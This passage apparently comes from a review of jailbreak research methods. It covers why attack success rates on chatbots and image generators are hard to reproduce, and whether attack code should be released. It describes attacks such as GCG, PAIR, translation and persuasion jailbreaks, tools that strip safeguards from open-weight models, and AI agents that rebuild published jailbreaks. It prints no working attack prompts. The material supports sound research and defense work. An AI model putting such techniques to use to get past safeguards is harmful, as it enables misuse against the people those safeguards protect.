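A bigger limitation is that the paper's readers never see the answers. The organisers wanted to study access to computing power across the field, and promised authors that the answers wouldn't affect acceptance. Reviewers and area chairs couldn't see them. (According to one of the two CVPR pages, a separate compute committee could; according to the other, the programme chairs could.) CVPR publishes only combined figures, and it promised to delete the links between forms and papers in December 2026, six months after the conference. So a team that wants to rerun the experiments in one of these papers still depends on what the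 authors chose to put in it.

The CVPR 2027 home page lists a compute report that the 2026 programme committee released on October 28 (CVPR). In an earlier newsletter, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, mlhonk (2026), who attended the conference in June, describes a strong correlation between acceptance and the number of GPUs but gives no figures. mlhonk attributes the correlation to teams with more hardware running more experiments, which makes them more likely to find something that works. That is plausible, but well-equipped laboratories may also have more experienced staff, and the correlation doesn't show how much each factor matters. The 2025 study of computing resources found that papers accepted at ICLR from 2022 to 2024 had used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but that the two distributions were very similar.

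### Who decides what is dangerous, and who pays for a rerun?

At USENIX Security, reviewers decide whether an attack is too dangerous to release. The calls for papers give examples of acceptable reasons for withholding one, but don't say how much harm is too much or how likely it has to be. Reviewers are security researchers, and someone who understands jailbreaks well may not know whether a chatbot's answer about chemistry would help anyone hurt people. Similar attacks could therefore easily get opposite decisions.

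The 2026 rules accepted the need to keep an attack private "before defenses are deployed", which suggests that this reason for withholding it no longer applies once defenses are in place. But the rules set no date for a later release and made nobody responsible for checking. The 2027 call uses the phrase "adversarial risk", which doesn't even imply that the withholding will end.

Under the artifact rules, authors also have to give a justification only when they withhold something. In 2026, a team publishing 200 harmful requests, for example, still had to discuss the consequences in an ethics appendix. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages that appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers still consider the ethics of every paper and can recommend rejection, which gives some protection against careless release, but they may have no written discussion of ethics to assess. The rules mostly leave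 the people involved to decide whether withholding an attack is right in a given case.

Reruns are voluntary at USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium. At USENIX they take place after the final version of the paper is due, so a team can still publish its result if it fails to earn the reproduced badge or never applies for it. The NeurIPS checklist and the CVPR form involve no rerun.

The IEEE symposium asks for experiments that take at most a day, and lets authors propose a smaller version of a longer experiment if they explain why it still supports their claims. Suppose an attack was tested on 200 requests and needs an hour of computing for each. In one day, a committee member with one machine could test 24 of them. If the attack succeeded on 12, the 95% interval for the true attack success rate (ASR) would run from about 31% to 69%. That would be enough to show that the attack works, but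 not to tell a published ASR of 65% from one of 40%.

More hardware would help, and USENIX asks authors whether they can lend the committee some. It wouldn't help with an attack on a commercial chatbot, because the committee needs paid access to the same version of the model. Neither conference's instructions cover who should pay for that access, or what to do if the developer has changed the model since the authors tested it. If the model has changed and the authors saved its answers, the committee can rescore them, but then has to decide whether that is enough for a reproduced badge.

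## Which details must be stated for an attack success rate to be repeated?

A second team can only match a published attack success rate (ASR) if it knows which model the first team attacked, how they ran it, how many tries they allowed, and who or what judged the outputs. When researchers changed these details, the ASR moved by anything from one percentage point to more than 90. The target's version, the number of tries and the judge can all make a large difference, and most papers don't even identify the version precisely.

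### The target

For *Chasing Shadows* (2026), Evertz, Risse and colleagues read 72 papers published in 2023 or 2024 at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences. Of these, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the language model used, and another nine gave too little for part of their work. None of the 62 papers discussed the problem. The percentage may be different for attack papers alone, because only about half of the 72 are about the security or safety of language models, while the rest use a model for jobs such as finding bugs in code.

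To see how much the missing detail matters, the team gave several OpenAI models a secret key and told them not to reveal it. They then tried about 1,000 times to extract the key from each snapshot (one exact, dated version of a model), using 16 kinds of attack.

| Public name | ASR by snapshot |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023), 16.11% (January 2024) |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023), 8.05% (June 2023) |
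| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023), 2.13% (January 2024), 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024), 0.10% (August 2024), 0.20% (November 2024) |

The attacks succeeded 5% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot and 16% on the newer one, so two papers could report these different rates for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" and both be right. The differences between snapshots of GPT-4 and of GPT-4 Turbo are small enough to be chance. Authors can't know how much the snapshot matters for a given model unless they test it.

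For a hosted model, Evertz and colleagues recommend stating the version identifier, the access date and the method of access, such as a website or a programming interface (API). The date is useful even with an exact identifier, because a provider can change a model without renaming it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" to help users notice such changes, and researchers can save this fingerprint with each answer.

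Open-weight models can also change while keeping the same name. Microsoft's update to its Phi-3 mini model significantly improved the model's benchmark scores, though Microsoft published results for both versions and identified the relevant commit (a saved state of the files). If authors give the commit, another team can download the same files.

They also need to give the numerical precision. People often compress open-weight models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, a step known as quantization. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on compressed models from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke:

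| Precision | CodeLlama 7B (Ollama) | CodeLlama 7B (TheBloke) | Llama 2 7B (Ollama) | Llama 2 7B (TheBloke) | Llama 3.1 8B (Ollama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
| 3-bit | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
| 4-bit | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5-bit | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6-bit | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
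| 8-bit | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Not compressed | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

The team concluded that heavily compressed models seem more vulnerable. The results for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit that conclusion, but the Ollama version of Llama 2 was hardest to attack when compressed to two bits.

A second team needs to know exactly which model file the authors ran and what software they used, because even the number of bits isn't enough to identify the model. At eight bits, the attacks succeeded against CodeLlama 14% of the time with the Ollama version and 63% with TheBloke's, although the success rates for the uncompressed versions were almost equal. All seven TheBloke percentages for CodeLlama match a whole number of successes out of 98, so they may come from far fewer attempts than the 1,000 the paper describes, but a gap this large would still not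 be chance.

### The system prompt and chat template

Before a chat model receives the user's words, software puts them into a chat template, a pattern of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply. Beyer and colleagues tested how much the template matters by running the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 100 requests in six slightly different ways, all of which they considered reasonable attempts at a correct setup.

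The attack success rate was 77% with the template that Meta, the model's developer, recommends, and 85% with the default template in a popular software library. It was 71% with Meta's template when the model was compressed to eight bits, and 47% with no system prompt.

With only 100 requests, some of these differences could be chance. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

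where p is the observed ASR and n is the number of requests. For 77 successes out of 100, this gives 0.77 ± 0.08, or about 69% to 85%. The results for the other template and the compressed model both fall within that range, while the 47% is far outside it.

All six runs used the same requests, however, so a better comparison is possible if the authors save the result for each one. Suppose the attack failed after compression on six requests where it had worked before, and no other results changed. If compression had no effect, there would be only about a 3% chance of such a one-sided result. But the same drop from 77 to 71 could also come from 20 requests where the attack stopped working and 14 where it started to, and the chance of a difference at least that large would then be about 40%. A reader who has only the two ASRs can't tell which happened.

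### The attack code

Small errors in the attack code can also have large effects. Llama 2 starts each reply with a whitespace token that is invisible in the finished text, and code that ignores this token would still run without an error message. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B, the ASR after 250 steps was 91% with code that accounted for the token and 63% with code that did not.

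*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox that implements twelve attacks, reports an ASR up to 28% higher from correcting tokenization and template details alone, with the same model, requests and attack algorithm. Tim Beyer worked on both projects, and both tested GCG on Llama 2, so the two results probably measure much the same effect and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Another of the toolbox's corrections removes attacks that work in the researchers' own program but not through a provider's interface. GCG searches for sequences of tokens, but a user of a hosted model can only send text, which the provider's software then divides into tokens. The software would merge some characters where two parts of the prompt meet, so some sequences can't result from any text.

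The toolbox checks the whole conversation for this problem, while older code checks only the part that the attack adds. Across 3,000 GCG runs, the toolbox rejected 56.4% of candidate sequences, compared with 54.7% for a widely used implementation. The stricter check seems to have little effect on the final ASR, which was 77% with it and 78% with the usual check in Beyer and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1.

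Researchers often save time by having a model answer several requests at once, but this can change its answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, *AdversariaLLM* found that the standard code for batches matched the output of a single run only 19% of the time, while its corrected code matched 71% of the time. In the paper's appendix, however, the same model's outputs agreed for an average of only 7.5 tokens before the correction and 53 after it. If 71% of outputs had matched for the full 256 tokens, the average would be at least 182, so the two tests must have measured different things. Both show a large improvement, though in the appendix the corrected code did slightly worse than the standard code on one of the six models tested.

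Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same program can send a different prompt the next day. To account for this, the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox saves every token the model receives, including the system prompt and the template's own markers. It also records the time and computation each attack uses. Researchers who don't use the toolbox can save the same information themselves.

### Why a fixed seed doesn't fix the output

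Many authors report a random seed, a number that makes the software draw the same "random" numbers each time. With the same seed, a model will make the same choice from the same list of probabilities, but the seed doesn't guarantee that the probabilities will be the same.

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model does a vast number of additions for each token. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), fast GPU software chooses the order of addition partly by how much work it has to do at once, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers in a batch than on its own. If the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one the model picks. The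 model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be quite different.

This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, so the seed has no effect.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes research by the company Thinking Machines Lab on why hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt. The calculation may give identical results for the same batch, but the server groups together whatever requests arrive at about the same moment, and a researcher can't control what other customers send. With an open-weight model, researchers can control the batch and use software designed to give the same result in any batch. Even so, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that a fixed seed, temperature zero and one request at a time may not guarantee the same output. Different hardware can also change the result.

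For an ASR based on hundreds of requests, many of these changes probably cancel out, as some refusals become answers and vice versa. They matter more when a paper makes a claim about a single request, or when two attacks differ by only a few percentage points. Authors can show how large the effect is by running the whole experiment several times and reporting every ASR. The seed is still worth stating, because it removes one source of variation.

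### How many tries, and with which settings?

Beyer and colleagues found that most researchers test models at temperature zero, although chatbot users usually get randomly sampled answers. A model that refuses at temperature zero may comply in some of its sampled answers. A paper therefore has to state the temperature, any limits on which tokens the model may choose, and the maximum length of an answer.

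A paper also has to state the number of tries, because the chance of at least one success grows with each try. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 tries will succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

This calculation can't convert a per-try ASR into a per-request ASR, though, because the chance of success differs between requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of tries across 100 requests. If every request has a 2% chance, about 87 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries. But if two requests succeed every time and the other 98 never do, the per-request ASR will still be 2% after 100 tries. Readers need a record of every try to tell which case is closer to the truth.

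Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition without an attack by sending 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B. They sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one try per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 tries, a language model acting as judge counted 50% of the requests as successes, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. A paper that gives its attack 100 tries at each request therefore needs to report the success rate for 100 tries without the attack.

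The same study reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna. DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario, got one answer per request and scored 32%. A rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers, from five separate searches, and scored 64%. When the team allowed both attacks at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. They note that this didn't test the number of answers alone, since the rewriting attack also went from five searches to one. Nor does the same cap on answers make the compute equal, because rewriting uses extra calls to the model.

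Many attacks have their own settings, and authors usually report only the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with nine combinations of instructions and number of rounds. The best had a success rate of 69%, but the average was 39.7%. They also tried 36 combinations for an attack that uses encoded text, where the best reached 81% and the average was 15.9%. For every request, at least one combination worked.

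Maple and colleagues propose that authors publish the attack success rate (ASR) for every combination they tested, along with the best ASR, the average ASR and the share of requests on which at least one combination worked. They also suggest measuring how far the best ASR exceeds the average with (best − average) ÷ best, which gives 0.425 for PAIR and 0.803 for the encoding attack.

The full list is useful, but the average depends on which settings the authors include. For PAIR, it covers runs with one, two and three rounds, and an attack with fewer rounds will do worse. If only the three-round runs count, the average rises to 59% and the measure falls to about 0.14. Authors could raise the measure again by adding settings that nobody would use. The share of requests on which any combination worked has a different problem, because 36 combinations also give the attack 36 tries. Repeating the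 best combination 36 times would probably have produced some of the same gain.

### Who decides what counts as a success?

The translation attacks that scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another come from a comparison in which Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, with the same 50 requests for each. They judged the results with keyword matching (which looks only for refusal phrases), a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and the language model Qwen3-30B. The table shows the average over the three models for five of the attacks and for the unchanged requests.

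| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the judges but last under the third, doing worse than the unchanged requests. The team read 50 of the answers, all from Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal.

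The trained classifier gave higher ASRs than the model judge for the translation attack and PAIR, but lower ASRs for the other three attacks. There is therefore no general way to convert one judge's ASR to another's. The model judge's scores seem the most plausible for translation, but nobody has properly checked its accuracy on these answers. The model judge, Qwen3-30B, also helped to run the persuasion attack and PAIR, so its scores may be biased towards answers it helped to obtain.

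If a study uses keyword matching to judge attacks, it must state its list of phrases as well as the type of judge, or a second team can't repeat the measurement. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 papers on jailbreaks and found that 23.1% of the evaluations used keyword matching, with lists that varied from study to study. Under one list, any answer containing "Hello!" counted as a refusal. Some longer lists included "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word would count as a failed attack.

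For a model judge, authors need to give the snapshot, the instructions, the temperature and the rule for turning scores into successes. Nguyen and colleagues used a published scoring method, StrongREJECT, in which a refusal scores zero and any other answer scores

(specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

with both ratings from 1 to 5. They counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer with the middle rating on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it fails under this rule but would pass if the rule were "0.5 or more".

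The snapshot matters for judges as well as targets. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study that had used a model, named only as GPT-4, to identify hateful tweets. One GPT-4 snapshot found 82% of the hateful tweets and another found 41%. Judging answers to harmful requests is a different task, but a difference that large could easily occur there too.

Judging mistakes also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers, independently each time. After 100 tries at each request, it will report a success on 87% of the requests even if the attack never worked, and the published ASR would look the same as one from real successes. Checking the judge on single answers would reveal only a 2% error rate, which most researchers would consider very good.

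Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The difference between the judges' results varied by up to 25% depending on the attack, so a judge that works well for one attack may not suit another. They recommend reporting the results of several judges and checking at least a small sample, such as 100 answers, by hand. If researchers also save the answers, another team can later apply a better judge without rerunning the attack.

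### Image generators

For an image generator, authors must also state several settings. The seed determines the random noise that the picture starts from. The sampler, also called the scheduler, is the procedure for turning that noise into a picture over a chosen number of steps. The guidance strength controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Authors must also state whether a safety filter was on and which program classified pictures as unsafe.

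Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, state nearly all of these details. They ran 1,000 prompts for sexual images on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with the Euler Discrete scheduler, 28 steps and a guidance strength of 3.5. The classifier NudeNet, at its default threshold of 0.2, marked 24% of the pictures as unsafe, while another classifier, SD-Checker, marked 54%.

The number of steps mattered much less. Cutting it from 28 to 16 raised the NudeNet rate by less than one percentage point. On another model, FLUX Dev, cutting the steps from 50 to 16 raised the rate from 25.6% to 28.1%. The model variant made more difference. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a faster version that needs only four steps, had a rate of 32%. If a paper names only "Stable Diffusion 3.5", readers can't tell which variant was attacked.

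Ziv and Sharif also generated five pictures from each prompt, using different seeds, and counted the prompt as unsafe if NudeNet marked any of them. This raised the rate from 24% to 52%. If each picture had independently had a 24% chance of being marked, the rate would have been about 75%. The lower figure suggests that some prompts nearly always produce nudity and others almost never do. As described above, this variation makes it difficult to convert between ASRs.

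*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) found an even larger gap between classifiers. One set of attack prompts had an average success rate of 51% under NudeNet, 12% under the Q16 classifier, and 1.5% under the Stable Diffusion safety filter. NudeNet specialises in nudity and Q16 covers other kinds of unsafe content, so each classifier may have been accurate at its own task. One way to address this is to use several classifiers and check whether the main conclusion holds under all of them. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained models on data with different proportions of unsafe images and scored their output with four classifiers. They required all four to rank the models in the same order.

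"ASR" can also mean different things for image generators. In *SafeGuider* (2025), it is the share of prompts that get past the filter when the defence is a separate filter, and the share of unsafe pictures when the defence is inside the model. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts a success only when the prompt passes a text filter and at least one of the resulting pictures is unsafe. An attack whose prompts all pass the filter but produce only harmless pictures would score 100% under *SafeGuider*'s rule for filters and zero under the 2026 paper's rule.

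Most of these settings take little space to report. *Keep It CALM* (2026) uses one sentence to give the scheduler, the usual seed (42) and the number of steps (50) for all its experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a file that lists the prompt, seed and guidance strength for every picture, and its program stops the evaluation if any prompt doesn't have exactly ten pictures. That check prevents an easily missed error, since a prompt with only eight pictures has fewer chances to produce an unsafe one.

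### What survives when a hosted model is withdrawn?

Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, other researchers can't run it, however fully a paper describes it. They can still check part of the result, but only if the authors saved enough material during the experiment.

The model's answers are the most useful things to save, since others can still score them after the model is no longer available. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the judge's scores and any output that the scoring program couldn't read. If researchers keep only the successful answers, nobody can calculate the ASR or look for successes that the judge missed. However, saved answers can't show how the model would have responded to new requests, and readers have to trust that the researchers saved every answer.

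Dated logs help to explain later failures. If an attack worked on 3 March and failed on 20 March, and the provider's system fingerprint changed in between, an update is a likely explanation, though the timing could be a coincidence. If the log gives only the month, the authors may have unknowingly mixed answers from two versions of the model.

Authors can also run the same attack on an open-weight model and publish that result alongside the hosted model's, so that other teams can test their own setups. Say the original team reports an ASR of 65% on a commercial chatbot and 80% on an open-weight model. A year later, a second team gets 20% on the chatbot's current version and 79% on the same open-weight model. The second team's code evidently works, so the chatbot has probably changed, perhaps because its developer trained it on the published prompts. If the second team had instead got 35%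 on the open-weight model, it would need to look for a mistake in its own setup or the original one before drawing any conclusion about the chatbot.

The open-weight result can't replace the missing one, because an attack that works on one model may not work on another. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed (47%) at least partly, or probably, applied findings from the tested models to other models without enough evidence. In the example, the 79% supports the claim about the open-weight model and shows that the code works, but the claim that the attack once succeeded on 65% of requests to the chatbot still depends on the saved answers.

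## When should attack code be released, restricted or withheld?

A second team may need an attack's code to reproduce the published result, even when the paper gives every setting, but anyone who downloads the code can also run the attack. The case for release is good when the developer has had time to fix the flaw or when the attack is already easy to obtain. It is weakest for a new, complex attack on a capable open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

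### The case for release

Supporters of releasing attack code argue first that it proves the attack works. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (2026), interviewed 16 people who write exploits, programs that demonstrate a software flaw by using it. One accepts an exploit as proof only if anyone can run the code and get the same result. Others write exploits so that people can reproduce a problem and fix it. On this view, readers shouldn't have to trust the authors, and a company will find it harder to dismiss a report that comes with working code.

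Defenders also want real attacks to test their systems against. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how AI researchers argued for sharing text generators on similar grounds in 2019. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, accepted that such models posed dangers but saw this as a reason to share them, since researchers need the tools to find and guard against malicious uses. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, added that malicious people could easily build their own and that secrecy is a poor defence. The JailbreakBench team reasoned similarly when it published its prompts.

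Published code can also help people detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns public exploits into rules for detecting the same activity in a computer's logs. For 33 of 37 flaws with a published detection rule, an exploit was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. Defenders could have used that time to write rules from the exploit, although attackers could also have been using it.

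### The case for restraint

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments carry over from computer security to AI. A publication can help both attackers and defenders, so they ask which side gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much defenders gain also depends on whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

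Publication makes the most difference to people who can use an attack but could not invent it. A skilled attacker can usually work from the paper alone, so releasing the code mostly helps less skilled attackers.

The case for publication tends to be stronger for software flaws because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw and installs automatically on many machines. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, where the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. A hosted chatbot is more like the software, since its developer can change it for every user at once. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep working after the developer publishes a safer version, so they are more like the locks.

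They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote this before ChatGPT, and their main examples were faked voices and fake text, which exploit people's trust in what they hear and read. They also set aside the other benefits of open science. Their conclusion doesn't settle what to do about jailbreaks, but the questions they raise still apply to them.

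Code also lets one person run an attack thousands of times. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that *Jailbreak Foundry*, their system for rebuilding published jailbreaks, may make misuse at scale easier. They call for responsible release practices, and they published their own code.

### Does published exploit code lead to more attacks?

Software security researchers have debated this question for decades, and they can test their arguments against records of real attacks. The results that weigh most heavily against release come from Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, as reported in Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers stayed ahead of defenders for 98 days. Exploited flaws with public exploit code were used in 15 times as many attacks as other flaws, against six times as many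 companies. The researchers found little sign that publishing code led anyone to patch faster or detect attacks earlier.

The 15-fold difference probably overstates the effect of publishing exploit code. Exploit writers and attackers both choose flaws that look useful. The first group also contains only flaws that attackers had used. It is unclear from the report whether the comparison group includes flaws that nobody ever attacked. If it does, some of the difference comes from how the groups were defined. In the same data, most flaws with public exploit code have no evidence of attacks, and about two-thirds of the exploitation seen in companies has no known public code.

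Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra describe a more balanced result on the LSE Business Review site. Their 2015 study used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms to compare flaws that researchers announced publicly at once with flaws that they first reported privately. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws started sooner and spread further, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. They infer that publicity made defenders act faster too. This is evidence about announcing a flaw, which is not quite the same as publishing code that exploits it.

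More recently, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied a group of mostly large US technology firms that got early access to an Anthropic model for finding software flaws. The firms disclosed many more flaws, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. The number of flaws that attackers used within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month. This estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate rise or fall, but it rules out a doubling. These firms were also finding and fixing flaws quickly, which makes publishing exploits less risky.

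Studies of this kind can go wrong if their data don't distinguish publishing an exploit from using one. In the first version of the data for *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, another 2026 paper, 40% of the "exploitation" records were only entries in a public exploit library. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

Exploit code can still do harm in individual cases. In December 2025, attackers used a public exploit for a flaw in a popular web framework against more than 50 organisations within hours, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. One developer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues distanced himself from the work after his exploit reached the wrong people and affected several organisations.

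Publishing exploit code probably makes attacks start sooner, especially when no patch exists yet. The evidence that it increases the total number of attacks is weaker.

The lesson about timing should apply to hosted models, whose developers can respond, but it is less reassuring for open-weight models. In Ransbotham and Mitra's data, early attacks ended early, presumably because defenders closed the hole. If nobody can close it, attacks would still start early but would not end early. Fixes may also be less complete for a chatbot than for ordinary software, since a developer might block the published prompts and miss a reworded version.

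### Misuse of published attacks on generative models

There is little evidence of people misusing attacks on generative models taken from research papers. Computer Weekly reported that Google's threat analysts had seen a "handful" of low-effort attempts by hackers to jailbreak its Gemini model with publicly known prompts. In one case, a hacking group got a short piece of file-conversion code and then a refusal.

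In a more serious case, a criminal posted their own jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum in March 2026 and was advertising a hacking tool based on it by late June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. Withholding academic code wouldn't have prevented this, but the case shows how quickly someone can turn a written description into a product.

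Tools that remove the safeguards from open-weight models have the largest documented spread of any attack code. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that journalists used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. The tool's creator says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that are connected with removing safeguards. About two-thirds of them hold compressed copies, so there are far fewer distinct models. The study also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to such a model.

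These figures show that the tools are popular, but they don't measure harm, because people also download altered models for research, fiction or curiosity. Harmful use would be hard to detect because developers have no record of what people do with models on their own computers. The lack of documented cases is therefore better evidence of little harm for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

### If an agent can rebuild the attack, why withhold the code?

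Withholding code achieves little if an attacker can give the paper to an AI agent and get a working program back. Fang and colleagues' agents produced working programs from papers for eight jailbreaks, with success rates on average less than five percentage points below the published ones. The agents ran on ordinary commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Agents can also rebuild software exploits. *FORGE*, a 2026 paper on automated exploitation, describes a system called CVE-GENIE that reproduced 51% of 841 known flaws from their public entries, at $2.77 each. About three-quarters of the failures came from trouble setting up the software or from reaching a limit on time or cost, so an attacker with more time or money would probably do better. Attackers may not need a paper at all, since agents in *Claudini*, another 2026 study, devised attacks on language models that beat more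 than 30 existing methods.

Agents have more trouble with complicated methods. GTA, a jailbreak that adapts over several turns, had only half its published success rate when rebuilt without the original code. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (October 2025) found that agents reproduced flaws in simple software libraries well but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login.

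The same difficulty appears in machine learning generally. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 conference papers to reproduce. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of those with code, data and trained models, but only 15% of those without code. The groups contained different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap. The team didn't test the strongest models, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time.

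Stronger models are likely to do better. Mosk cites a US government test of how well models develop working exploits. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model scored 57.2 on it, while the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored about 40. Any protection from withholding code may therefore last months rather than years.

Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated part of this argument. They object to judging publication by what the most capable attackers can do, because many attackers have less skill and money. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and ask researchers to choose the policy they would want their whole field to follow. The first objection is weaker now that AI agents can do much of the skilled work, but it still applies to methods that agents can't rebuild.

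An imperfect rebuild is also more useful to an attacker than to someone checking the paper. An attacker whose version of GTA works half the time can try again, while a researcher with the same version can't tell whether the paper or the rebuild is at fault. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, published in August 2026, reports that a replication agent called Faraday failed on several results that its developers were confident were sound. For attacks of moderate complexity, withholding the code may therefore hinder checking more than it hinders misuse.

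### Between full release and none

The usual compromise in software is to tell the developer first and publish later. JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a blog post that argues from a defender's point of view, describes a broad consensus for publishing details once everyone involved has had reasonable time to fix the flaw. Kelechi Kalu, who co-wrote a guide to research ethics, gives similar advice in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. Researchers should set a deadline, or a slow developer could delay the paper indefinitely. After the deadline, readers can check the code and run it on any model they can still get, but they can't confirm that the attack worked on the hosted model before the fix. Researchers should therefore save their outputs and logs before notifying anyone.

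Authors can also delay releasing the code for a fixed period after the paper comes out. One of the exploit developers in Al Alsadi and colleagues' study waits a year or two before publishing a fully working exploit. During a delay, readers can check only the written method and any logs the authors share, and the hosted model may disappear before the code is released. A delay can also fail to keep the work private. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 text generator in stages in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile.

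Access on request lets authors choose who gets the code. The Grover team shared its larger models by email for several months before making them public. Approved readers can check everything, while the rest have to rely on the paper. There seem to be no good figures on how often attack researchers answer such requests. Salunkhe and colleagues counted anything that required permission as unavailable, which is harsh, but a second team can't plan around a request that may go unanswered. "Available on request" is more useful if the authors also state who decides, on what grounds and how soon.

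*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a November 2026 paper, shows how little some restrictions do. Its authors removed the refusals from ten open-weight models and published most of the altered versions openly, because other people had already released similar ones. They found no such release for OLMo-2-32B, so they required users to request access to their versions, but every request is approved automatically. They withheld their versions of Gemma-2-27B because its licence might forbid sharing them, although other people's altered versions are already public.

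Some attacks use a program to search for text that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers can publish the program without the text it found. A reader with enough computing power can repeat the search on the same open-weight model and compare success rates, but can't check the exact prompts that the researchers used on a commercial chatbot. An attacker also has to run the search, which is an obstacle if it takes weeks on many GPUs but not if it takes an hour on one.

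A conference's artifact committee can run code that never becomes public, if the conference allows such exemptions. Readers then know that a few independent people reproduced the result once, but they can't look for errors the committee missed, try the attack on a newer model or use it to test a defence. Sharing code confidentially also carries some risk of a leak. One exploit developer told Al Alsadi and colleagues that he rarely shares his full code with vendors because he had heard of exploits appearing online days after somebody submitted them.

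### Reporting channels and legal protection

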